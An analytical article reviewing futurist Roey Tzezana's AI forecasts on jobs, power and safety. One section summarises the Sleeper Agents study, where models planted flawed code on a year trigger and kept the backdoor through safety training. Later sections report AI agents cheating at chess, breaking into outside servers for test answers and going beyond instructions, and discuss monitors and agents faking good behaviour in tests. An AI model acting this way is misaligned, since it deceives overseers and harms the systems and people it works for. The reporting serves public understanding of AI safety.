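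In January 2023 Tzezana told the daily Israel Hayom that managers were already starting to dismiss staff because of AI. He expected junior programmers to be affected early, partly through reduced hiring. A company that had planned to hire ten beginners might hire eight and have an AI tool do the rest of the work. He said AI would need to do only a tenth of workers' tasks to cause a "shockwave".

That example assumes the company wants a fixed amount of software. Eight programmers can do the work of ten if AI makes each 25% more productive, but if cheaper software leads customers to order 25% more, the company still needs all ten. Both outcomes have happened before. The number of weavers in American textile mills grew for decades after power looms took over most of the work, whereas computers eliminated most typesetting jobs.

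Tzezana returned to programmers that April in Hayadan's *Even programmers are starting to fear that ChatGPT will replace them*. He interviewed "L.", who managed 60 people at a large technology company and whose boss had asked whether ChatGPT could replace the junior ones. L. tried it and found the code inelegant but better than a beginner's, with small mistakes that a non-programmer would miss. L. guessed that AI was up to a decade away from working out the next logical step in a project by itself. Tzezana correctly expected it sooner. By 2026, coding agents could plan and finish substantial jobs with little help.

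His advice in the article was to become a "big winner", through advanced expertise, through curiosity and motivation, or through strategic and critical thinking. He ended by saying that everyone could be one. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same article that one highly skilled person could replace a whole department. If one member of a ten-person department can do all the work, the other nine need something else to do, however motivated they are. A tool that everyone uses well also gives nobody an advantage. "The One Man Team" therefore already implied the gloomier forecast of 2026, although Tzezana presented the idea as good news.

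### Who controls AI?

Tzezana described his early view of AI's dangers in a talk at the Bloomfield Science Museum in Jerusalem, probably in 2017 or 2018. According to Hayadan's *The fear is not about artificial intelligence*, he accepted that AI might develop desires of its own and threaten humanity in 50 years. For the coming decades, he said, people needed to fear whoever controlled the most advanced systems rather than AI escaping human control, because those systems could bring great power over other countries.

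He took the same position in the 2023 interview, which also echoes *Rulers of the Future*. He said that with AI, the Stasi or the KGB could have got into everyone's smartphone, and that a government today could quietly limit who sees an embarrassing photograph. He wanted "extremely tight supervision" of any state that decides which values AI applies.

Tzezana also raised the principal-agent problem. For example, someone who hires an estate agent wants the best price, while the agent may prefer a quick sale. AI has no will of its own and so no competing interests, he said, which might make it look like the perfect agent. But the companies that build it want to make money and can bias it on purpose, and it can also pick up biases by accident from historical data. His example was software that advises judges on whether defendants will reoffend and rates Black defendants as riskier because of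 past patterns. Tzezana said such patterns might be accurate and asked how society should use them to help people. He accepts the patterns a little too readily, because the data usually record arrests or convictions. If the police watch one group more closely, the software will overestimate how much more often that group reoffends.

His longer-term forecast in the interview is hard to score. Asked when artificial superintelligence would arrive, he agreed with the American futurist Ray Kurzweil on about 2045, but he called it "AGI", artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI at about the human level. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, and 2045 is his date for the much larger change he calls the singularity. Tzezana also said that GPT-3 could already count as AGI for text, and by that definition the forecast had already come true when he made it.

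### Models with hidden behaviour

Tzezana's January 2024 article in Hayadan, *When the artificial intelligence is poisoned against the users*, begins with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's worry that attackers could plant text on the internet so that any model trained on it would misbehave when it encountered a certain trigger. Tzezana compared such a model to a spy who lives as an ordinary citizen until ordered to act.

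He then described *Sleeper Agents*, a study by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. In some cases the training only made the model look safer, since it behaved well until the trigger appeared. Tzezana cautioned that the study did not show that ordinary commercial models were compromised.

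He expected AI companies to solve the problem, either by filtering their training data better or by detecting the poisoning afterwards. "It won't be easy, but it will happen," he wrote. Later research partly supports him. In April 2024 Anthropic reported that a simple detector could identify, from the models' internal activity, when the company's own sleeper agents were about to misbehave, though behaviour that researchers plant deliberately may be easier to find than behaviour nobody knows about. In 2025 Anthropic and British researchers found that a few hundred poisoned documents could plant a simple trigger in models of quite different sizes, so filtering has to be very thorough.

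In the article, a hacker or intelligence agency poisons the model, which fits Tzezana's older view that people are the danger. He also forecast that within a decade AI would code as well as a full-time developer, and some organisations would have replaced most of their human developers.

### Will programmers become plumbers?

In the podcast with Weissberg in July 2026, Tzezana predicted that many high-tech workers would realise they had no choice and move to blue-collar work. He repeated the forecast on 1 December at Globes' Israel Business Conference. Nevo Shafir's report, *הייטקיסט יהיה אינסטלטור?* (2026) ("Will a high-tech worker be a plumber?"), takes its headline from the forecast.

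He had written something different three years earlier. In April 2023 he called the common assumption that welders, cooks and taxi drivers would be the ones in trouble over the coming decade "probably still true", though he warned that office workers were exposed too. By 2026 he saw blue-collar work as the safer option. The change is reasonable, since AI had improved much faster at writing code than robots had at fixing pipes in old buildings. But Tzezana had also told Israel Hayom that he warned about the threat to white-collar jobs "over a decade ago". If so, his public position has moved back and forth more than he implied.

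There is some sign that his 2023 warning about beginners was right. In July 2026 Globes referred to a "juniors' crisis" in high-tech as a familiar fact, in Gali Weinreb's interview *יש לו 7 תארים והוא בטוח* (2026) ("He has seven degrees and he's certain"). The phrase doesn't show how many people are affected or how much of the problem is due to AI.

Employment totals are little help in judging the larger forecast. Israeli high-tech employed roughly 400,000 people in 2025, a little over a tenth of the country's employees, and the number had barely grown since 2022. The slowdown began before AI could do much of a programmer's work, and higher interest rates, weaker investment and the war are all plausible causes. The totals also do not show what jobs people take after leaving high-tech. Testing the forecast would require tracing former high-tech workers to their next jobs to see whether the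 share in manual trades had risen since 2022. No Israeli figures of this kind for 2025 or 2026 could be found, so the forecast remains untested.

It is also vague, and the published summaries of the podcast and the conference session give neither a number nor a date. "Many" could mean 2% of the workforce, or 8,000 people, whom the trades could probably absorb without much difficulty. If it means 20%, or 80,000 people, the move would push down pay in the trades they joined and change the country's economy.

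Pay is a reason to expect the smaller figure. The average high-tech salary in Israel is more than twice the national average, and a programmer who loses a job will normally look for other office work before retraining as an electrician. Manual trades become the only choice if AI also takes much of the work in banking, administration and marketing. Tzezana may well believe that this will happen, but that is a much bigger claim than one about programmers.

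Some Israeli computer scientists are far more optimistic. In October 2026 more than 700 researchers, lecturers and students discussed the field's future at a conference that Ben-Gurion University's computing faculty initiated. The trade publication People and Computers headlined its report *ה-AI פותחת את תור הזהב של תחום מדעי המחשב* (2026) ("AI is opening the golden age of computer science"). Faculties that need students have an interest in promoting this view. The two views are compatible, because a science can flourish while companies hire fewer beginners to write routine code.

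### Yoffe's alternative, and the preference for robots

At the December conference, the trend analyst Adi Yoffe answered that people should "take the 100% job and cut it into pieces". This could mean one person holding several part-time jobs, or several people sharing the work that remains.

If AI takes over a fifth of the hours worked by 100 employees on 40-hour weeks, their employer can keep 80 people full-time and dismiss 20, or keep all 100 at 32 hours. Sharing the hours lets everyone keep their skills and contacts, but each person earns a fifth less unless the employer passes on some of the savings. It works much less well if AI takes over 90% of the hours, because a four-hour week at the old hourly rate wouldn't pay enough to live on. Yoffe's proposal is advice about how to respond, so it doesn't contradict Tzezana's forecast. Employers could divide jobs in the early years, and more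 people could still leave the sector later.

On the podcast, Tzezana also raised the real possibility that people will prefer robots to other people. It is unclear which roles he had in mind. Someone might prefer a robot for help with washing, because it is less embarrassing, and still want a human teacher. In 2023 he had stressed the opposite preference, at least in art. When he sent people AI-written songs, they found the songs rather empty because no human effort had gone into them. He compared this to someone on a motorbike beating the sprinter Usain Bolt, which nobody would much want to watch.

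The two ideas are compatible if people value human effort in a song or a race and care only about the result when a pipe leaks. But that makes blue-collar work less safe from automation. Plumbers are safe while robots can't do the job, but once robots can, customers who only want the leak fixed will have little reason to keep paying a person. A programmer who retrains as a plumber at 45 might get a good 20 years out of the trade, or might have to retrain again after five. Whether retraining is good advice depends heavily on which is more likely.

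### The Silicon Club lecture

Tzezana's main statement on AI safety is a lecture he gave on 12 October 2026 at the ANU Museum in Tel Aviv. He spoke to the Silicon Club, a forum of Israeli high-tech chief executives, at an evening on the dangers of autonomous AI systems. Blizovsky reports that Tzezana cited several cases of AI agents breaking rules, including cheating at chess in an experiment and intruding on another company's systems.

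He had discussed one such case on the radio in July, after OpenAI models got into outside servers while looking for the answers to a test. Maariv's *הבינה המלאכותית ברחה מהמעבדה* (2026) ("The AI escaped from the laboratory") quotes him comparing the model to "a desperate student". The comparison is useful because a student who steals the answers wants to pass and doesn't want to harm the university. It misleads if people take it to mean that the model felt desperate, or knew it was doing wrong in the way a student would.

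Systems that feel nothing can behave like this too. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. Scientific American makes the same point about today's agents, which "need no independent agenda to cause damage". This undermines the suggestion Tzezana considered in 2023, that AI might serve people faithfully because it has no will of its own. An agent without a will can still pursue a badly worded goal in ways its owner would not have allowed.

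His central argument to the executives was that the danger comes from combining individually useful improvements. A company might first let an assistant read its email, then let it write replies, and later give it access to the payment system. Each step saves time and passes its own review. After the last one, a fraudulent message could lead the assistant to pay a criminal, which was impossible when it could only read email. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten capabilities need ten reviews, but they form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and few companies will check them all.

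Tzezana called for AI agents to be isolated, overseen and tested for safety. Isolation keeps an agent away from systems it does not need. Oversight means that a person or another program watches the agent and can stop it. Safety testing is meant to reveal bad behaviour before the agent does real work. The measures work best together. If each independently missed one dangerous action in ten, only one in a thousand would get past all three. The real figure would probably be higher, because an agent clever enough to fake good behaviour in a test may also be good at hiding things from a monitor.

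Testing can itself be risky. Scientific American describes an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute in which some agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have finished the task as intended. The agents did not break out of their isolated environment, but the institute had given them internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters to measure their full abilities. It also had no purpose-built system for watching the tests live.

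The incidents are good evidence that the behaviour is possible, but much weaker evidence of how often a company using an ordinary agent would see it. Moshe Karako, an expert whom CTech interviewed in August 2026, pointed out that they happened in laboratories and test environments, and that most models in everyday use have protections. He also acknowledged that in some cases agents had acted against real systems outside the test.

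### How good is the desert kite analogy?

The desert kite, the stone trap Tzezana opened the lecture with, is a useful analogy for gradual loss of control. No single step along the wall is the mistake, so an animal that checks only whether the next step is safe will walk all the way in. Turning back also gets harder. A company that hands its bookkeeping to an AI agent can reverse the decision in the first month, but after five years the bookkeepers have left, nobody remembers how the old system worked, and the company may keep using an agent it no longer trusts.

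The analogy is weaker on intention, because hunters built the kites, knew where the walls led and waited at the end. AI has no equivalent of the hunters, and nobody knows whether there is an enclosure. A closer story is Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. The Israeli technology-policy scholar Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler used that image for the AI race in *שוליית הקוסם ומרוץ הבינה המלאכותית* (2026) ("The sorcerer's apprentice and the AI race"). In Goethe's story, the person at fault wanted help with the chores, but the story lacks the gradual approach that makes the kite vivid.

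People can also see the walls and, unlike antelope in a kite, warn one another and discuss the danger. Pilots named the kites in the 1920s after seeing their shapes from the air, and AI developers have something like that view. Shwartz Altshuler writes that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly warned that AI was close to becoming smarter than people in important fields, including AI development. Researchers who met in Singapore that May cited the growing use of autonomous agents as one reason for updating *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

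Companies can agree that they should be more careful and still keep going, because one that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Tzezana had described this pressure in New York, when he told businesses that their competitors would pass them if they did not adopt AI. An executive who heard both talks would have good reason both to adopt agents quickly and to hold back. Isolation and testing let a company do some of both, but they take time, which its competitors are trying to save.

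The kite analogy also cannot show that the danger is real. Commercial aviation and electricity grew through a series of useful steps too, and someone could have told the same story about either. The case for caution has to depend on how agents behave.

### The SHIELD.ai Institute

Blizovsky describes Tzezana as co-founder and chief research officer of the SHIELD.ai Institute, which works on AI safety. That article is the only source found for the institute so far, and no website, founding date, staff list or publication has turned up. It could be an established group with a low profile or little more than a plan. Weissberg's podcast page in July gives only Tzezana's university affiliation, so the institute may be new. It is separate from Shield AI, an American company that makes military drones, and from other businesses called Shield.
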